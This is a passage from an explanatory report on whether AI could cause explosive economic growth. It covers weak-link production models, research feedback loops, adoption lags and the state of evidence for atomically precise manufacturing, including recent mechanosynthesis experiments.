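Binder's reply that people freed from 19 tasks could all move to the twentieth addresses the main reason growth economists doubt an industrial explosion. Most of them expect machines to do more and more work, but they also expect that some tasks will not be automated for decades, and a few such tasks can hold back a whole economy. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, according to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In that theory, a complicated process can go no faster than its hardest-to-replace part allows. Jones calls such parts weak links.

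### A formula for weak links

Jones and Tonetti turn the idea into a formula. If every task matters equally, output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Within a task, machines and people can replace each other freely, so yᵢ is the sum of what they each do. One task cannot easily replace another, so σ is below one and r is negative. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so doing an enormous amount of one task adds little.

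Suppose a bakery has two tasks, baking and serving, and σ is 0.5, which makes r equal to −1. With one unit of each task, output is 1. If a robot bakes nine units while the assistant still serves one, the average of 1/9 and 1 is 5/9, and output is the reciprocal, 1.8. An infinitely fast robot would raise output to at most 2.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. σ should be lower than these estimates, because they include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. Spending on computers is also evidence that σ is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other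 inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

### Workers who stay and workers who move

The formula shows how much output could rise if machines did almost everything. Suppose people do one unit of every task today. Machines then take over all but a share h of the tasks, and do an unlimited amount of each one they take over. The automated tasks add zero to the average, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero.

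If the remaining workers carry on as before and nobody joins them, each remaining task still produces one unit, and output becomes

Y = (h × 1^r)^(1/r) = h^(σ/(σ − 1))

If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/h times as many workers and produces 1/h units:

Y = (h × (1/h)^r)^(1/r) = h^(σ/(σ − 1)) × 1/h = h^(1/(σ − 1))

Both exponents are negative and h is less than one, so output rises in both cases. The table shows by how much.

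| σ | Output if one task in 20 is left and nobody moves | Output if one task in 20 is left and everyone moves | Share of tasks that can be left for a 100-fold rise, if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 1 in 10 |

Binder's 20-fold figure applies when σ is near zero, which is a cautious assumption about how easily tasks replace one another. The figure also depends on an optimistic assumption about workers, that all of them move to the work machines cannot do.

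Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expects workers to move. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". That is plausible for a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time with clients, but less plausible, at least for the first few years, for an accountant whose remaining openings are in nursing or roofing. The figures for workers who move are therefore upper limits, and the economy would start nearer to the figures for workers who stay.

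People don't do every task today, but allowing for that changes the result little. In 2023 labour received about 58 percent of American business income. With that share and σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over all but about one in 21 of the tasks people now do for output to rise a hundredfold.

### Why infinite software would add only 2 percent

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given in May, told Stanford business school alumni that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer. The claim sounds absurd, but it follows from the formula for workers who stay. If an input that accounts for a share s of GDP becomes unlimited, output is multiplied by

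(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. In that case, output rises by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from the published article, 19 percent, for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs.

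These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, assuming that displaced office workers do no other work, nobody builds extra machines, and the free software leads to no inventions. Relaxing these assumptions makes a large difference. Suppose capital, desk work and manual work each account for a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and the freed desk workers double the manual workforce. Output then rises by about 48 percent. If machines also stopped being scarce, output would reach 3.2 times its original level.

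The 2 percent figure also refers to unlimited amounts of what software does now, whereas human-level AI would automate new tasks that people do now. So the remark is a good reason to doubt that cheap code alone will transform the economy, but it isn't evidence about full automation.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti studied American private business from 1950 to 2023 to see how quickly weak links had disappeared. They wanted to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after counting extra machines and hours of work. This growth was 1.2 percent a year.

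In Jones and Tonetti's model, switching to a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They suggest, for example, that without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

Measuring this requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each date. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They argue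 that labour costs are highest where people find the work hard, and that such work is often easy for machines (Moravec's paradox).

On these assumptions, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only used better machines for tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This strongly supports the idea of weak links, because it means better machines help little until they spread to more tasks.

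The evidence depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates, though. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in a disclaimer in their January version they called it the weak link in their results. When they assumed that the true rate of automation was half as high, the gap between machines and people in private business shrank from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then extended the model into the future. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by humans hold it back.

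The results have changed from version to version. In January 2026, they found that if past patterns continued, output would be only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. These became the best-known numbers from the study, but they are out of date. The March version has two scenarios. If automation continues as it has in business generally, income per person is 13 percent above trend in 2060. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income means only that the formula stops being usable, but the growth before that point would be very fast.)

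A later version of the study shows even faster growth. Peter McCluskey, on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that it lowers σ to 0.2 and that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in its fastest scenario, which Jones's slides call "Moore's Law everywhere". At that rate the economy would double in under six years, although many people cite the study for slow growth.

That scenario may already be too fast. In the March version, it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual American rate. The slow scenario may be too slow, because it assumes that AI will spread from task to task at the pace of earlier machines.

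Weak links mostly delay full automation, so they matter less for the test forecast, which covers only the 15 years after full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines do the last task.

### Aiming research at the weak links

Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responded to the January version, but the later versions still have the features it criticises.

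In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task at once, whereas Coey expects firms to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. The incentive to do so would be strong. If people still did one task in 20 and σ were 0.3, automating half of those tasks would multiply output by 2.7 under the formula, once the workers had moved to the other half. But firms have always had an incentive of this kind, and the record since 1950 already includes its effects. Hospitals, for example, would have paid a great deal for a machine that could nurse patients, and nobody has built one.

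Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, meaning AI systems whose numbers grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people, but only as fast as general progress makes the machines good enough at each task. Digital workers that could learn almost any job would add to the labour force, whose slow growth is the main constraint in the model. The model also does not allow people and machines to share a task. If AI helps a nurse care for more patients, a weak link becomes stronger without being automated. The AI-directed workers described earlier would raise output in this way.

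The most serious objection is that the past may be a poor guide to new kinds of machines. McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that the study's data end too early to show this. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

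The date looks too early for physical work, given the results of the robot tests and the limits on humanoid production described earlier. McCluskey is more convincing in arguing that σ matters much less once no human task is a weak link. The main limits would then be things such as energy. Unlike a shortage of adult workers, a shortage of energy is something machines can ease, by building power stations.

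Weak links therefore remain a strong objection to forecasts of vast growth from AI that does most of the work. At 95 percent automation and with σ between 0.2 and 0.3, output might only double or quadruple until workers moved. The objection is much weaker when machines can do everything, but it still applies if households still want some services from people, the source of the cost disease described earlier. If such services make up a fifth of what households want, and σ is 0.3 for consumption too, real consumption could rise only about tenfold, even with unlimited goods and everyone working in those services, and the test forecast would fail.

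### When machines do the research

Binder's growth rates mostly assume known production methods, and automated research could improve those methods much faster than people do now. But good ideas get harder to find. The share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Jones and Tonetti build this into their model with the rule

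new ideas per year = q × R × Q^(−2)

where R is spending on research, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. To keep Q growing at the same percentage rate, R must rise eightfold each time Q doubles.

Growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in ideas leads, through higher output and more research, to a further increase of more than 1 percent, because each round is then larger than the last. Jones and Tonetti calculate a further increase of about 0.95 percent if past patterns continue, and about 2 percent if every industry resembles computer manufacturing. Even 0.95 percent would eventually bring growth of 19 percent a year, but getting there would take far longer than a lifetime.

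Coey complains that a single stock of ideas cannot describe AI that improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better algorithms can help chip designers, and better chips can help algorithm researchers. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, which assumes full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, output heads for infinity within six years.

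Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. The simulation's most useful lesson is that automating a small part of many research fields could matter a great deal once AI has taken over software research.

Adding researchers also has limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume any number of researchers can divide up the work, so doubling them always speeds up progress by the same proportion. That is implausible when the number of AI researchers explodes. Ten thousand of them can read every paper on a disease in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for the mice in an experiment to age. The article still treats a technological explosion as probable, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

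The weak-link formula also applies to research. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI could do unlimited amounts of half the tasks in cancer research, and σ were 0.5, then under the formula for workers who stay, research would go twice as fast. Software research needs fewer experiments with cells, patients or furnaces, so it should speed up much more than medicine or materials science.

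### Slow adoption and regulation

Machines can take decades to spread through an economy after they become able to do a job. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that the switch was not complete until the 1940s. Computers also spread slowly. Nineteen years after the first microprocessor, people worldwide were buying only about 20 million personal computers a year.

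Setup costs like those of the IBM forecasting system are one reason for such delays, because a small firm may not have enough work to repay them. *AI and Scale* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models this for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. In its projection, only 23 percent of American firms have automated with computer vision by 2035, even though computing keeps getting cheaper, but those firms employ 60 percent of workers. Adoption can therefore look slow when measured by the share of firms, even if most workers already feel its effects.

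Human-level AI should spread faster than electricity did, because it could use the documents, screens and phones that offices already have and do much of its own setup. Firms would still have to build factories for robots and rearrange workplaces to suit them. Any delay in doing so would use up part of the test forecast's 15 years. On Binder's figures, if the boom took five years to begin, households would consume about ten times as much as today after 15 years, instead of 77 times as much.

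Governments could slow growth further by regulating AI. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth from AI and the objections to it, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive and considered explosive growth plausible, but warned against high confidence. They left several questions open, including how strictly governments would regulate AI.

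The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of how much a rule could limit output. A law that reserves certain work for people deliberately creates a weak link. If the law covered one task in 50, output could still rise 50-fold even with σ near zero, provided that workers moved into the reserved jobs. The test forecast would fail, but there could still be an enormous boom. A ban on new factories or power lines would do far more damage, because machines could not work around it. Binder's reply that such bans would move the boom abroad applies to goods that countries trade, but much less to homes and health care.

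### What the statistics show so far

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), the best-known cautious forecast, multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI would take on by the saving on that work. For example, a 15 percent saving on 5 percent of the work would raise productivity by 0.75 percent. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu's result was less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for the next decade, and that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The higher estimate is nearly twice the roughly 0.38 points a year that steam power added in its best decades.

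The method is sound for small changes, but the assumption that AI would handle only simple tasks has held up poorly. By May 2026, Jones could cite an AI model that had beaten every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam, and AI has since improved well beyond that. The estimate is now best read as a forecast of what AI would have done if it had stopped improving in 2024.

National productivity statistics have only begun to show possible signs of AI's effect. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the evidence, at first found that the gains in studies of individual workers and firms were missing from national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote that signs of AI's effect were appearing. Such a revision is weak evidence, because other causes can also raise productivity for a year or two.

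Many years of modest economic growth would not rule out full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep some. The fast scenario is easier to check because it requires growth above 6 percent a year by 2030. If American growth is still about 2 percent then, the fast scenario will have been wrong, but machines might still do every task eventually.

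## Judge the case for atomically precise manufacturing

The growth rates calculated so far assume that factories still melt, cut, mould and bolt things together, with machines doing the work. Atomically precise manufacturing, or APM, would replace most of those methods with molecular machines that place reactive molecules exactly. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992) and calculated that a factory of such machines could copy itself within hours. Nobody has built one, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone could.

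### From molecules to a finished object

In ordinary chemistry, vast numbers of molecules drift in a liquid until some collide in the right way. An APM machine would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and bring it to within about 0.1 nanometres of a chosen spot on the growing object. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The molecule would bond to the spot and the tool would pull away, leaving the object a few atoms larger. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis.

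Drexler proposes machinery that would guide chemical reactions between molecules, and he considers popular accounts of machines picking up single atoms inaccurate. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, already does something similar when it joins small molecules in the order set by a strand of RNA. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, points out that ribosomes perform every basic operation APM needs. But they make flexible chains in warm water, whereas Drexler's factory would make hard solids such as diamond.

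Single molecules would then have to become usable objects. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe Drexler's design for a desktop factory. Small organic molecules enter in a solution, and sorting machinery turns them the same way. Mills press them together into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms join the blocks into bigger blocks, larger and slower arms join those, and ten stages produce a 20-centimetre product weighing about a kilogram. Drexler compares this to robots assembling a car from a thousand parts, smaller robots assembling each part from a thousand smaller ones, and so on. Ten levels would get from molecules to the car.

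### Why small machines work fast

*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists the main claims in *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes), and such factories could double the capital stock in the same time.

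The speed comes from the size. An arm one metre long whose hand moves at one metre a second takes about a second to cross its reach. An arm 100 nanometres long, moving at the same speed, takes a ten-millionth of a second. The small arm carries a much smaller load, but it also weighs much less. If an arm of length L carries a load in proportion to its own weight, and its hand moves at speed v, then

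time to move its own weight ∝ L³ / (L³ × v/L) = L/v

so an arm ten million times shorter moves its own weight ten million times sooner. Drexler does not need the small machines to move quickly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes molecules travelling at 10 centimetres a second, spaced one nanometre apart. At that speed, 100 million of them pass any point each second.

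The claim that the factory could make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds is at least consistent with the other claims. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, an arm working a million times a second adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. Freitas and Merkle write that thousands of arms would fit in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide. At 1,000 arms per cube, they would all fit in five cubic centimetres, about a teaspoon, which leaves plenty of room in a desktop machine for power, cooling and conveyors. It is uncertain whether such arms would work and how long they would last.

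### What the products would cost

The case for low prices has three parts. The raw materials would be common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The factory would need little labour because software would run it. And because one factory could build another, new factories would cost little more than their own materials and energy. This last part would lower prices the most. A factory that cost a million dollars and made a kilogram an hour for a year would add $114 to the price of each kilogram, while a copy that cost $1,000 would add 11 cents.

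The remaining cost is mostly energy and materials. *The Spiral of Capability*, published by the Foresight Institute, puts the energy at about a dollar per kilogram of product. The reasoning is that building a block should take roughly as much energy as burning the same weight of wood or coal releases. The institute promotes nanotechnology, and Drexler once chaired it. Another of its pages puts the eventual minimum for materials and energy together at tens of cents per kilogram. These estimates leave out patents, legal costs and regulation, all of which can keep prices high, as the iPod and the patented pump showed.

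Early machines would be far more expensive to run. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first-generation design, powered by sound waves, would use only about 0.001 percent of the energy supplied to it. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 per kilogram. They expect later designs to do much better, and estimate that mature systems would need at most about 100 million joules per kilogram, or $2.80 at the same electricity price. The argument for cheap goods therefore relies on a roughly 40,000-fold improvement over their first design.

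Some researchers who study the effects of APM set a threshold for large economic consequences: the machines must make complex products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produce their own weight within three days. Drexler's desktop factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram an hour, 72 times faster than the threshold requires. Its products would cost a dollar a kilogram, a thousandth of the limit. Drexler's figures could therefore be badly wrong and APM would still matter. Products from the first-generation design, however, would cost a hundred times the limit.

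Passing the threshold would not make everything cheap. At $1,000 a kilogram, a 10-kilogram shelf would cost $10,000. The first worthwhile products would be things that are already very expensive for their weight. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the active surfaces of computer chips cost about $6.9 million a kilogram, so even the $100,000 machine might be worth using to make them. Furniture and building materials would have to cost close to a dollar a kilogram to make, or be redesigned to use much less material. Drexler claims APM could make parts with a tensile strength of 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, about 100 times that of ordinary structural steel, so a cable could be far thinner. A shelf could not be thinned as much, because it also has to resist bending and diamond is only about five times as stiff as steel. APM would not reduce the cost of the land under a house.

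### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in which nanotechnology is the third stage, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. Ordinary factories would eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build. Smaller machines could exceed that limit, because small objects are quicker to build and can take in more material for their weight.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast a population of machines could ever double by looking at living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a population can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit for machines. At some point the machines would have to stop copying themselves and start building the more complicated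 machines a modern economy needs, following either built-in rules or instructions from AI.

These comparisons prove that something complex can copy itself in days, but not that people or AI can design such a thing. A fruit fly also has an easier task than a factory, because it eats fruit and yeast that already contain the sugars and proteins it needs, and it makes only more flies. Machines that double an economy would have to start from rock, air and sunlight, and make power lines and houses too. Binder's cheapest solar film, which needs no molecular machines, could double in ten days to a month at best, so an engineering estimate gives a similar limit.

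Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth would fill up before robots could double their numbers that fast. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there would be enough for 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. If their learning curves held that far, a doubling time that started at one year would fall to a few days at the slow end of their range and a few hours in the middle. But the fast end of their range already gave an implausible $100 robot after a thousandfold expansion, and this result depends on a learning curve holding through a billionfold one. The calculation also leaves out factories and infrastructure, which might not improve as quickly.

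If machines multiplied even as fast as rats, doubling every six weeks, a hundredfold rise in manufactured goods would take about nine months, so the test forecast would be easy to meet for those goods. The forecast could also be met if APM arrived late. On Binder's figures, households consume about ten times as much as today after ten years of full automation. If rat-speed machines appeared then, the remaining tenfold rise in goods would take about five months. APM would not speed up services that only people can provide.

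### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises two objections that Smalley published in 2001. The "fat fingers" objection is that controlling a reaction means controlling ten or so atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection is that the atoms of a manipulator would bond to whatever it carried, so the manipulator could not release it.

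Drexler replied that ten manipulators would be impossible but that nobody needs them. A single tool with about three atoms at its tip can do the job, because the molecule's other surroundings hold it in place. On stickiness, Drexler cited experiments in which researchers had picked up single atoms and put them down. A tool can release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the object being built than to the tool, and chemists can choose materials that meet this condition. This answers the claim that placement is impossible in principle, but each reaction in a factory would need its own pair of materials, and only experiments can show whether enough pairs exist.

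Part of the dispute was about a separate idea, a "universal assembler" able to build anything, which Smalley criticised. Drexler had used that phrase as a heading in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers, but he told Open Philanthropy that the same book said assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Smalley and Drexler had a final exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. No one Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the correspondence had settled whether APM is feasible.

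### Heat

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, raised a different problem. At room temperature, everything the size of a molecule shakes constantly. Cells use the shaking, which lets molecules drift to where they are needed, but a machine that must hit a target 0.1 nanometres wide has to overcome it.

Drexler's answer is to make the parts stiff. If a part behaves like a spring with stiffness k, the typical distance that heat moves it is

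σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Suppose the whole arm, with the molecule it holds, has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. At room temperature σ is then 0.02 nanometres, and the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres to one side or the other about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces that to about once in 300 billion. A part a hundred times floppier than the first would miss more often than not.

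The formula supports Drexler on the narrow point, because hard solids such as diamond can be stiff enough. Rintamaki, who is generally sympathetic, says *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with the criticisms of this kind that Jones makes in his book. But the formula also shows why getting started is so hard. Today's best molecular machines are proteins, which are floppy, and Drexler accepts that machines built from them could not position small molecules precisely enough. He proposes using these machines to build slightly harder ones, which would build harder ones still. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although no specific technical reason ruled it out.

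### The experiments that stalled

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, doubted that the method would work for every material or scale up to large objects. He did more than most critics to find out, winning a British research grant to test mechanosynthesis with atomic force microscopes, which probe a surface with a very sharp tip. But nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Researchers often reshape a tip by pushing it into the surface, which leaves the arrangement partly to chance, so a reaction that works with one tip may fail with the next.

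Some early results were encouraging. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel, though xenon atoms rest on the metal without forming strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone. Rintamaki calls the period that followed an experimental dark age.

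In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed a theoretical design for a minimal set of tools that could build diamond, and calculated that the reactions should work. According to Rintamaki, no published experiment had directly followed up on it as of 2024. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because few laboratories were trying. Drexler's plans also received little of the public money for nanotechnology, most of which went to materials and small-scale chemistry.

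The supporters' designs also had gaps. Chris Phoenix, who favours the technology, wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that none of the earlier proposals had enough detail for anyone to estimate how difficult or useful they would be.

### What the 2006 review found

Both sides sometimes cite the US National Research Council, which examined the idea at the request of Congress. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme and spent four pages on the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed. According to Open Philanthropy's review, the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it declined to rely on them, writing that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." It found the proposals hard to evaluate because nobody had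 demonstrated many of the underlying ideas, and it recommended funding experiments linked to the theory.

The report neither endorsed APM nor refuted it. The committee found no error in four pages, which is too little to check a whole book of physics, and it asked for experiments without calling the idea impossible. Drexler describes the recommendations as favourable, which is fair as far as the call for funding goes.

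The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more dismissive, writing in a report that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But Open Philanthropy found that the report covered the subject in only parts of two pages, drew on little besides the Smalley correspondence, one paper and one chemist's opinion, and seemed to be about universal assemblers. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed, including Jones and Moriarty, generally thought some form of APM was plausible in principle.

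### Eighteen carbon atoms

The experiments the committee asked for have begun to appear. They come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

The company deals with the problem of the unknown tip by inverting the microscope's usual arrangement. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) scattered tall, rigid molecules over a silicon surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a tip whose structure the chemists know because they made it. It images the chip and can also react with it. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a single chosen hydrogen atom from the chip without the help of a voltage.

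Removing atoms is easier than adding them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report the first controlled building. Their tool molecule is a small cage with three legs that fix it to the silicon below. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it does not react too early. The researchers:

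1. knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip to leave two reactive spots;
2. remove the iodine cap with a higher voltage, away from the building site;
3. line the molecule up with the spots and switch the voltage off;
4. bring the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking a new image after each step, until the carbon pair bonds to the silicon;
5. pull the chip back, which breaks the bond to the germanium and leaves the carbon behind.

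This placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Placing a second pair beside the first worked in 71 of 73 attempts. The team then added more carbon on top, extending one pair into a chain of four atoms in 45 of 49 attempts and its neighbour in 27 of 32. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, and the structures stayed intact for days or weeks. The team did all of this in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

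The results show that the tool can let go, so the stickiness Smalley objected to is not fatal. It can still cause trouble. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the failures it pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead, and the team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon strengthened the tool's grip, and the new molecule removed silicon atoms in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. That is good evidence that chemists can design tools for a purpose, though 100 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent. Crowding may also be a problem, as Smalley warned. On the coated silicon, the lowest success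 rate, 84 percent, came in the step where a new carbon chain had to form beside an existing one, possibly because the two reacted with each other. With only 32 attempts, it could also be chance.

Compared with a factory, these are very early results:

| | Shown by mid-2026 | Drexler's design |
|---|---|---|
| Largest structure | 18 carbon atoms, on a surface | one robot arm of about 4 million atoms |
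| Failures when adding material | about 1 in 15 | 1 in a trillion |
| Temperature | −269 °C | room temperature |
| Tools | each molecule delivers one load | the arm keeps receiving fresh tools |
| Speed | a new image after every 0.05-nanometre step | a million operations a second |

At a 93 percent success rate, only about one attempt in a thousand would get through 100 steps without a mistake. Even at one step a minute, which is optimistic given the time imaging takes, a single microscope would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ years to place a kilogram of carbon two atoms at a time. The proposal is to use the microscope only to build the first small molecular machines, which would then build others, but no one has yet built such a machine this way.

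The team also works for a company that wants to sell the technology and has filed patents on parts of it. The data behind the silicon-removal work are not public. That is a reason to want another laboratory to repeat the experiments. However, the published counts include the failures, and the team checked its images against simulations and images from fresh molecules.

### The protein route

Drexler prefers to begin with proteins instead. In a 1981 paper, he proposed designing proteins that fold into molecular machinery, which would then position reactive molecules. Designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape was extremely difficult, and progress was disappointing for 40 years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed the obstacle, through programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts how a protein will fold, and newer ones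 that design proteins to order.

An early machine on this route would be a kind of 3D printer, made of biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that light-controlled motors could move its working head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover reactive spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the water would stick to them. Random molecular motion would move much of the material into place, as it does in a cell, which avoids Jones's objection while the machine works in water. Later machines would gradually replace the water with mechanical conveyors and the soft parts with harder ones.

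AI has made protein design much easier, but besides proteins of the right shape, the printer would need motors, a frame and a way to cope with errors. Its accuracy of about a nanometre is also ten times too coarse for Drexler's final factory. Drexler says the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several further generations of materials and devices. The soft route avoids much of the heat problem at the start and the microscope route avoids floppy parts, so progress on one does not depend on the other.

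### Evidence that should move an estimate

The test forecast does not depend on APM, because Binder's figures come close to the forecast using methods that already exist. Drexler likewise writes that AI-driven advances in robotics and production have broadly similar implications and that nanotechnology is less important than it might seem. APM matters much more for judging claims that the economy could double in weeks or that almost any product could cost a dollar a kilogram. Those claims deserve far less confidence than the calculations about steel and electricity.

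The 2026 experiments should raise estimates of the chance that mechanosynthesis can work, since the lack of demonstrations was the committee's main difficulty in 2006. They should raise estimates of the chance of a factory by much less, because most of the steps from mechanosynthesis to a factory remain untried. Rintamaki lists five steps: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a large object. The Ottawa team has done the first, and its four-atom chains are a small start on the second.

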